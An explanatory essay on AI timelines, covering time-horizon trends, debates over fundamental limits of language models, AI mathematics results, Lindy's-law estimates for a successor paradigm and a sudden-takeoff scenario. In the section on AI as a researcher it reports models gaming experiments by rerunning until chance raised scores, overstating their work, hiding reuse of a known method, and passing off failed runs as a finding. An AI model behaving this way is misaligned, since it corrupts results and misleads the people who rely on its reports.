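New evidence about pace can also update the whole model. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They discarded every simulation that didn't match the estimate. This is the calculation in A's table, with a likelihood of one for a match and zero for anything else. The remaining simulations reached superhuman AI researchers much sooner. When they also required the acceleration in May to have been only 1.2-fold, the dates moved somewhat later. Because the observation was so unlikely under the model, it was also evidence against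 the model, and they began looking for what was wrong with it.

### Greenblatt's reasoning after GPT-5

Progress can be faster than usual and still too slow for the earliest dates. Ryan Greenblatt gave an example in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5. He had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might push the time horizon to eight hours by then, but it was only a little over two hours. The horizon had still doubled every 135 days that year, compared with a long-run average of about 210 days.

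He expected AI to automate research soon only if it could first do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. For that to happen by the start of 2028, the length of tasks AI could do at that reliability would have to double every 96 days, and he put the chance at about 25%. At the doubling time he expected, 170 days, AI was four years away from doing month-long tasks. After that, he thought fully automating research engineering would probably take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI research would take perhaps another three to 18 months.

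Greenblatt estimated the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 and by the start of 2033. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives his probability that AI first becomes able to do this between those dates.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

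His probability for 2029–2032 rose even though his overall timeline became longer. Scaling up the probabilities of all later dates in proportion would have given those years 28.3%. He gave them slightly more, so he seems to have treated the evidence as slightly favouring them over later dates, although his figures are too rough for the difference to mean much. With A's conditional risks of 50%, 35% and 20% for the three periods, his revision would lower the overall risk from 31.25% to 29%. The drop is only a little over two percentage points, even though the earliest period lost two-fifths of its probability, because half of that lost probability moved to 2029–2032.

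He also saw a reasonable case for raising the chance of automation by 2033. Steady progress made a sudden surge less likely, but it also made it less likely that AI had nearly reached a plateau after GPT-4. He judged that the lower chance of a surge mattered more and reduced his estimate from 50% to 45%.

| Course of progress | Starting probability | Chance of an on-trend year | Probability afterwards | Arrival before 2029 | Arrival before 2033 |
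|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 25% | 30% | 14.3% | 80% | 95% |
| Steady | 45% | 80% | 68.6% | 5% | 60% |
| Plateau | 30% | 30% | 17.1% | 0% | 5% |

Before the on-trend year, this forecaster gives arrival a 22% chance before 2029 and a 52% chance before 2033. After it, the first figure falls to 15% and the second rises to 56%. If the forecaster had thought a plateau unlikely from the start, and had given the three courses 30%, 60% and 10%, the chance of arrival before 2033 would instead have fallen from 65% to 62.5%. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly an on-trend year supports each course of progress and still revise the chance of arrival before 2033 in opposite directions, because they began with different probabilities of a plateau.

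### A delay, slower growth or a ceiling

Slow progress could mean that AI has been delayed by a few months, that it is now improving more slowly, or that it is approaching a limit. All three make early arrival less likely, but they affect later dates very differently. Suppose the time horizon starts at two hours and would normally double every four months. The next table shows the horizon in hours if progress stops for the first six months and then resumes, if the doubling time lengthens to five months, and if growth follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 hours.

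| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Six-month delay | 5.7 | 45 | 362 |
| Doubling every five months | 10.6 | 56 | 294 |
| Ceiling at 100 hours | 14 | 57 | 91 |

The ceiling slows progress the most in the long run, but after a year it is the hardest of the three slowdowns to notice. After two years, all three give horizons between 45 and 57 hours, too close to tell apart with measurements as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. By the third year, growth has returned to its old rate after the delay, continues at a steady lower rate in the second case, and has almost stopped under the ceiling. Forecasters therefore need to track the growth rate over several models. Until growth visibly slows, small differences in the data also imply very different ceilings, which is why METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its own data.

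Tracking inputs such as computing power and research staff can help to identify the cause of a slowdown sooner. If a data centre was late or a training run was postponed, the next models should improve at the old rate, and every later milestone slips by about the same amount. If computing power or research staff are also growing more slowly, the rate of progress has probably fallen. The rate could also fall because a temporary boost has ended. In late 2025, Kokotajlo thought the faster progress since 2024 might be due to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't keep doing once it uses most of their computing power. Greenblatt similarly suspected that one model, OpenAI's o3, had caused a one-time jump in 2025. When such a boost ends, growth returns to its earlier rate, which can look like a halt to anyone who extrapolated from the boost.

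A ceiling would be more plausible if progress kept slowing on many different tests while companies continued to add computing power and staff. Scores on a single test may flatten because AI has solved nearly everything in it. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so an apparent halt there would have been a limit of the test. In METR's simpler forecasting model, which doesn't use time horizons, progress would "hit a wall" only if growth in computing power and human labour slowed around 2030, there was no breakthrough in how AI systems are built, and companies had nothing new to spend on usefully. Without a wall or a deliberate slowdown, the model puts automation after 2036 only if software becomes much harder to improve and AI, as it gets better, also takes over research tasks much more slowly than expected.

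A six-month delay moves only the probability in the six months before 2030 out of A's first period, and most of it moves to early in the next decade. Slower growth spreads the possible arrival dates over more years. A ceiling on the current method delays arrival until someone finds another method, so much of the probability may move to the second half of the century or to no arrival at all.

### The measurements of November 2026

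The latest figures show no slowdown of any of these kinds on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the AI abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. In METR's earlier chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and still shows exponential growth in some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026, it will reach a work-month in May 2027 and a work-year in summer 2028. If it doubles every seven months instead, it will reach them in spring 2028 and mid-2030. A year at the four-month pace counts as fast by A's standard.

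Models do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, but had too little earlier data to be confident.

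The gap may be much larger in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's general index, and critics question whether that index is suitable. They also suggest that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of both companies.

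If AI's time horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, it would lag by five doublings, or about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. In that case, the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the benchmark one, and a forecast based on the benchmark would be too early by a larger margin for each later milestone. How much this matters for superintelligence depends on whether AI can automate AI research mainly through tasks with checkable answers or must first become good at messier ones.

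## What would count as evidence of fundamental limits in large language models

A large language model may do badly at messy work because nobody has trained it well enough yet, or because no system of its kind could do better. A fundamental limit would remain even with more computing power, more data, better tools or a modest redesign. A present weakness can look the same on a test, but a later model of the same kind overcomes it. An economic limit means the method would work but would cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

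People disagree about what counts as a modest redesign. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argues that no known method of improving AI will lead to AGI, but he also thinks the missing idea could be a slight change to today's models. If it is, one person could say that language models had failed, and another that they had needed one more improvement.

To change the forecast, a limit must also block a capability the forecast depends on. For example, an AI that never learned to judge whether another book would fit on a shelf might still automate AI research.

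### What the mathematical proofs rule out

Language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers. A hard question gets no more layers than an easy one, which limits how much step-by-step work the model can do in a single pass.

According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ or below. These are problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is fixed and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Suppose a model is given a list of swaps between pairs of cups in a row of five and has to give their final order. The result of each swap depends on the earlier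 ones, and most experts believe that these circuits can't handle lists of every length, though nobody has proved it.

The limit changes once the model can write out its reasoning. It reads each token back before producing the next, so the text serves as memory and each token adds another pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of length n, and other results cover the end of the range.

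| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but only problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Every task that needs a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

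The fourth row comes from the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) and the last from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). In the proofs, the transformer imitates a simple computer by writing down its state after each step, so a computation of a million steps takes on the order of a million written tokens.

By the definition above, the limit of a single pass is not fundamental, because developers removed it with a modest change when they trained models to reason in writing.

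One objection is that the strongest results assume the model can store numbers with more and more digits as a computation gets longer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that real models use a fixed number of digits, and that a transformer with this restriction can't imitate every possible computer. But the precision needed grows by only about one binary digit each time the length of the computation doubles. A laptop also has a fixed memory, so it can't run every possible program either.

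The other, more serious objection is that the proofs show that some setting of the network's weights would perform the task, but training may never find it. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that practical transformers operate far below their theoretical limits. In 2021, the success rate of OpenAI's coding model Codex fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain, so five more operations would have cut it by a factor of at least 32. Later models did better, which no theorem had ruled out.

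A proof of a fundamental limit would have to show that a model cannot do something people can do, even when the model can write, take notes and run programs. The results about a single forward pass don't cover such a model, and they don't rule out anything people can do.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave language models four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

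The Apple team compared models that reason in writing before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and written reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model scored zero on hard puzzles. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models started to write less, although they were well short of their limit on length. Even when the team supplied a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of disks.

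Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a grant-making foundation, replied within days in a short paper written with Claude. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, had no solution, so the models were bound to fail. For the largest Towers of Hanoi, a full list of moves would not fit in the permitted output. When Lawsen asked instead for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one that worked. He later said the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the unsolvable puzzles were a real flaw in the study.

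The limit on output length can't explain all the failures. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, and the models could use 64,000. But a model that makes occasional errors will fail suddenly as the list of moves grows. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution at two levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
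|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 3.8% |

So a collapse between 7 and 12 disks needs no special explanation. A model that made a tenth as many slips would get about three disks further before failing. Slips don't explain why the reasoning got shorter on harder puzzles, which is still the most interesting of Apple's findings.

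Two later experiments help distinguish weaknesses from fundamental limits. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they could give their answer in stages, so the failure was partly real. But once the team removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

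The Apple team found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, and other people worked around it with programs and voting. But those people chose the program or how to divide the task, and Meyerson's team gave the model the strategy. The puzzle results therefore don't show whether a model can find such a method when nobody suggests it.

### Rising costs

A method can also become hard to improve, without failing at anything in particular, if each gain takes far more computing power than the last. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated how much more is needed, using charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A model can improve by reasoning for longer about each question or by getting more reinforcement learning beforehand. On a mathematics competition, raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computing power for reasoning. Ord calculated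 that the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much computing power for that training.

On these charts, the increase needed in reinforcement learning is the square of the increase needed in reasoning for the same gain. Ord also treated a new generation of GPT models as worth about 1,000 times as much reasoning. Each new generation used to require 100 times as much computing power for the initial training on text. Matching that generation's gain through reinforcement learning would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

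Companies could ignore this at first because they used so little computing power for reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as the initial training, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of each use of the model.

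Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so reasoning that is expensive when a model comes out soon becomes affordable. It also said the published data on reinforcement learning was too limited to support firm conclusions. The second point is stronger, because Ord's ratio depends on a couple of charts from one company. The first shows that today's abilities will get cheaper, but Ord was asking how much it costs to go beyond them.

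Later models offer a partial check on whether gains came mostly from longer reasoning. If they did, better models should take longer over each task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Some of the improvement must have come from something other than more time per task, though OpenAI doesn't say how much came from reinforcement learning.

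Even if Ord's ratios are right, they describe an economic limit. If computing power for AI keeps tripling each year, developers will have 10,000 times as much after a little over eight years, and better methods could shorten the wait. The ratios would be evidence of a fundamental limit only if scores levelled off below human performance no matter how much developers spent.

### Learning on the job

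The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the most important thing language models lack is the ability to learn on the job. Employees become useful over months, as they pick up how an organisation works and learn from their mistakes, whereas a language model starts each session from the same state. Patel compared giving it longer instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next one written notes.

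Epoch AI tests a small part of this ability by having models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially from one play to the next, and that they gain almost as much from practice as people do. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. These notes don't change the underlying network, so this is close to what Patel thought would be inadequate. Ten plays of one game test far less than a year in a job would, but a total inability to learn from experience no longer looks like a plausible limit.

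Other abilities lag further behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes a test of inferring what pictures and videos imply but don't show, such as what happened just before a scene. People score 93.1 and Astra, the best model, scores 53.6. Two Chinese models score about 26. If the best model does twice as well as others of the same basic kind, later models may well do better still.

AI's success rate at ordinary paid work is low but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, from start to finish. The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to another issue of Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). A forecaster who saw only the 2025 figure might have suspected a fundamental limit.

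### Ruthenis's predictions

Ruthenis argued in March 2025 that a language model's abilities are isolated points in the space of possible problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are problems whose solutions were in the training data. A model can therefore be superb at one task and hopeless at a very similar one, which would be strange in a person. As a task goes on, it drifts away from anything the model has memorised, and the model loses track of it. More training adds points and makes the failures harder to notice, but on this view it never produces general intelligence.

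He also made predictions that people can now check.

| Ruthenis's prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks | Looks wrong: OpenAI's models have solved open problems in mathematics |
| Longer reasoning will probably not lead to mathematics "being solved" | Looks wrong, or soon will |
| Reinforcement learning will not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check | Unsettled: models are still much weaker there, but improving |
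| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics, but right about some of AI's machine-learning research |
| Language models will still be tools in the 2030s, with no AGI and no programmers that work alone | Too early to say |

The first row needs a qualification because Ruthenis used "GPT-6" to mean a model with about 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier one, which he thought might arrive by 2029. OpenAI instead gave the name to a model that combined advances in initial training with reinforcement learning, so his claim about size alone remains untested. His broader prediction, that nothing important would come from the known methods, has done badly.

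He allowed one exception. If mathematics were solved, he wrote, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold. He also expected rival views to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025, but they did not.

One reader asked a proponent of fundamental limits what would change his mind, and complained that his examples amounted to AGI itself. Another reader defended him, because AI researchers have often assumed that a task needs general intelligence and then seen a narrow program do it. But the second reader conceded that if only near-AGI performance counts against the theory, nobody who holds it will see AGI coming until the last moment.

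### Famous proofs

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it.

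The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six months of other AI results in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists an OpenAI proof about distances between points in May, its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and hundreds of further results in October. Anyone who thinks that language models can only repeat what they have read has to explain these results. One possible explanation is that AI is unusually good at combining existing ideas. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human mathematicians had access to the same ideas and hadn't found the combination. If combining existing ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is not obvious what that method couldn't do.

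Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that Claude did not find the proof alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof without him. This fairly limits what the proof shows about AI's ability to do independent research, and it fits Ruthenis's claim that people supply a small but essential amount of judgment. The objection applies much less to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

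The more important disagreement is about how far mathematical ability carries over to other tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

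### AI as a researcher

AI research is a good test of this disagreement because it is technical and its results are measurable, but choosing what to try takes judgment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a training method that matched the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

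GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After Epoch AI accounted for the extra time, the figure was 15%. The idea also seemed to come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, despite writing in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Their write-ups also overstated how original and useful the methods were.

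The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it.

This result counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's argument, because the models did badly even though the task had a definite test. A likely reason is that tests differ in speed and reliability. Lean can check a step in a proof quickly and with near certainty. A training run takes hours of scarce computing time and returns a score that varies by chance, so a researcher has to judge which few ideas deserve a trial and whether a small gain is real, and the models judged both badly.

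This result is weaker evidence of a permanent limit. Epoch AI has reported on only one invention so far, and it compared the models with a method good enough to publish. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to find anything as good. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Agents show the same weakness on research questions that can't be graded with a single score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a July 2026 report on two case studies, tested agents on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

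Epoch AI has also graded models on its own staff's work, from planning research to designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average but passed none of the tasks, because a manager would have sent all of the work back. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI could now do it.

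*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in November either. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than the October leaders. That is fast progress for a few weeks if the two sets of tasks were about equally hard. Most of the remaining faults were errors of judgment, such as relying on a first attempt or failing to pick out the main finding.

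The evidence from 2026 therefore fits a present weakness in judgment better than a fundamental limit, though it doesn't rule one out. Models could keep improving on these tests and still fall short of the best human researchers. They could also match those researchers without improving much on the tests, if being able to try far more ideas means they need less of this judgment.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

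A single failed benchmark is weak evidence of a fundamental limit. People tend to build new benchmarks from tasks that current AI can't do, because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. Suppose a forecaster puts a 20% chance on a fundamental limit, and then every current model fails a new benchmark. If the forecaster thinks this result had a 95% chance of happening with a limit and a 70% chance without one, the chance of a limit rises only to about 25%.

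Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, show how quickly such a failure can disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and its successor, Astra, scored 99.9%. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement. But if changing the settings was enough to produce it, the earlier failure was even weaker evidence of a fundamental limit.

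A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence of a fundamental limit if researchers have ruled out ordinary explanations. The task must have a solution, the model needs enough time and a long enough output limit to reach it, and people should have attempted it under the same conditions. The researchers should then let the model write programs, take notes and check its work. If it still fails, and models trained with 10 or 100 times the computing power fail in the same way, a fundamental limit becomes much more likely.

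A lasting plateau across several methods would be stronger evidence still. Suppose that for two years, companies keep increasing their computing power, data and research staff, but larger initial training runs, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools all stop producing gains. The plateau would have to appear at several companies and on tests that still have room for improvement. If the same forecaster gives this plateau a 60% chance with a fundamental limit and a 5% chance without one, seeing it would raise their probability of a limit from 20% to 75%. Inputs would have to keep rising, because a plateau after investment collapsed could simply reflect a lack of money. There was no such plateau in late 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were then still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

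Ruthenis's theory suggests a more specific test. If models learn separate tricks, training them on one kind of work should improve them little at related kinds, even as the models grow. Researchers could train models of increasing size in a field with easily checked answers, then measure how much they improve in a related field where checking is hard. Near-zero improvement at every size would support his view, even if headline scores kept rising.

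The most convincing evidence might be a differently built AI that learned a job from a few weeks of experience, using a small fraction of the computing power, while the largest language models still could not learn it. Few people would then blame the language models' failure on a lack of training. This evidence would come too late to be much use as a warning, though, because the replacement for language models would already exist.

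## What such limits would do to dates and to risk

If researchers established that language models can't become superintelligent, however much computing power and training they get, superintelligence before 2030 would be very unlikely. The risk of catastrophe over the rest of the century would depend on how long it takes to find another paradigm, how fast the new kind of AI goes from human level to superintelligence, and how hard it is to align.

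### How long a successor might take

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) disputes the view, held by many people who doubt language models, that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Alexander thinks the time until superintelligence depends on how much of today's AI the successor to language models can keep. He expects it to keep neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Yann LeCun thinks deep learning may be enough without language models, while Gary Marcus expects that something besides deep learning will also be needed.

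The missing idea might therefore be about as important as the transformer, which appeared in 2017, or modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. He estimates when another idea that important will come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something nine years old will probably last about nine more. This gives a successor to the transformer a 25% chance of appearing within three years and 50% within nine.

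Both figures follow from the assumption that today is equally likely to be any point in the transformer's reign. There is then a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of it. If so, the nine years so far make up at least three-quarters of the total, and at most three years remain. More generally, the reign ends within T years if the nine years so far make up at least 9/(9 + T) of it, and the probability of that is:

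1 − 9/(9 + T) = T/(9 + T)

The next table applies the same formula to ideas of other ages. The last row, which Alexander doesn't use, assumes that AI needs an advance as big as the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers.

| Last advance of the size needed | Age in 2026 | Successor within 3 years | Within 10 years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 25% | 53% | 2035 |
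| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% | 38% | 2042 |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 5% | 14% | 2085 |

The choice of row moves the median by up to 50 years, and nobody knows how big the missing idea is. Even within the first row, the formula's 95% range for the transformer's successor runs from less than three months to 351 years.

### Testing Lindy's law

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) applies the general form of the rule to cases where people already know roughly what to expect. For a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, the rule gives a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. It goes wrong because we know a lot about human lifespans. Caves argues that learning something's age should only rule out shorter durations, as it did for Forecaster A when 2030 passed without superintelligence. The result then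 depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand, and T/(9 + T) is correct only if those beliefs matched a particular probability distribution.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) derives that shape from a continuous version of Laplace's rule, in which breakthroughs occur at a constant but unknown rate and every rate up to some high maximum is initially considered equally likely. After nine years without a breakthrough, the estimated chance of one is about one in nine a year, and the probability of one within the next T years is almost exactly T/(9 + T).

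This is a reasonable model of a search for an unknown idea, so Alexander's rule is less arbitrary here than it is for a birthday party. But he assumes that only one new idea is needed. In the same model, the chance of two breakthroughs within T years is the square of T/(9 + T), which is 6% within three years and 25% within nine. The median wait is almost 22 years for two breakthroughs, compared with nine years for one.

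Ord also warns that Lindy's law generally stops working once a forecaster knows anything more about the case. We know that the number of AI researchers has grown enormously, so Alexander treats the law as an upper bound on the wait. He expects progress to speed up further once AI does some of the research. Ord's mathematics gives Alexander some support, because the Lindy effect disappears if the underlying rate of breakthroughs grows exponentially.

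But most of those researchers weren't looking for a successor to the transformer. Alexander himself thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. Nine years spent mostly on improving the transformer are weak evidence about how long replacing it would take.

Others expect a much longer wait. In a 2025 online debate, one participant argued that without language models there was no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. If language models showed some intelligence and then stalled, that wouldn't mean AGI was one insight away.

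Another participant replied that cheap computing power is itself a reason to expect AGI sooner. A training run that uses roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030, so far more people will be able to test new ideas at that scale. Even so, the participant gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if progress in language models stalled. Alexander's formula gives 20% only if the last comparable idea is 40 years old, which would place it between the multilayer perceptron and deep learning.

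These estimates are all guesses, but few justify ignoring the next 20 years. The forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) puts transformative AI two to ten years away, even though its author doesn't think transformers will lead to it.

### Idle chips, AI assistants and lost investment

A new paradigm could advance faster than the last one because the chips already exist. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. If someone invented a successor in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. If language-model progress stalled, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where language models had stopped, at about the same rate as before.

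On that view, extrapolating from language models still gives the best forecast, even if they can't reach AGI themselves. But this assumes that one of the existing proposals works and can make good use of chips and data centres designed for something else. If nobody has had the right idea yet, idle chips would shorten only the time from its discovery to AGI.

Language models could also help find their own replacement, which is why *Beliefs and position mid 2026* puts more weight on the early part of its range. How much they would help depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose a search would take people nine years, half spent on programming and experiments and half on arriving at the right idea. AI that made the first half ten times as fast would cut the search to about five years, but speeding up that half alone could never cut it below four and a half. In Epoch AI's experiment, models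 failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which suggests that having good ideas may remain the slow part.

A proof that language models had reached their limit could also frighten investors and slow the search. Suppose research effort grew by 50% a year from 2017 to 2026. The total effort since the transformer would equal about 2.4 years of work at today's level. If Lindy's law applies to effort instead of years, the median wait is 2.4 years if effort stays at today's level and nearly ten if a crash cuts it to a quarter. The rule can therefore give a much earlier date than Alexander's or a later one, depending on how far investment falls.

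### A sudden takeoff from a small team

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to align AI, thinks the successor to language models would be more dangerous than they are. In *Foom & Doom 2* ("foom" is slang for a very abrupt takeoff), Byrnes (2025) expects it to use the same learning methods as the human brain. He also expects it to resemble MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program that learned by trial and error, more than a language model. He thinks this AI will probably arrive in five to 25 years.

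Byrnes's case for an abrupt takeoff starts with the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout, and that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for the whole body fit into about 25,000 genes. Nobody has discovered the algorithm yet. Once someone does, he guesses, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the largest language model of 2022. A small team could therefore make the breakthrough, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could copy it.

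The early versions would also give little warning. A language model becomes useful early in its development because it can reproduce what people have written. An AI that learned only from its own experience would look worthless next to a language model until it reached human understanding. Byrnes therefore thinks its developers would have finished nearly all the work by the time it did anything impressive. He estimates that superintelligence would take at most another 30 person-years of research and would follow within about two years. It could even emerge from the same training run.

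Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with Byrnes about the early versions. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that developers will build a worse AGI of this kind before they build a full one, and will probably use language models as components of it. Improvement would then be more continuous. He also points out that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, and estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans took 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

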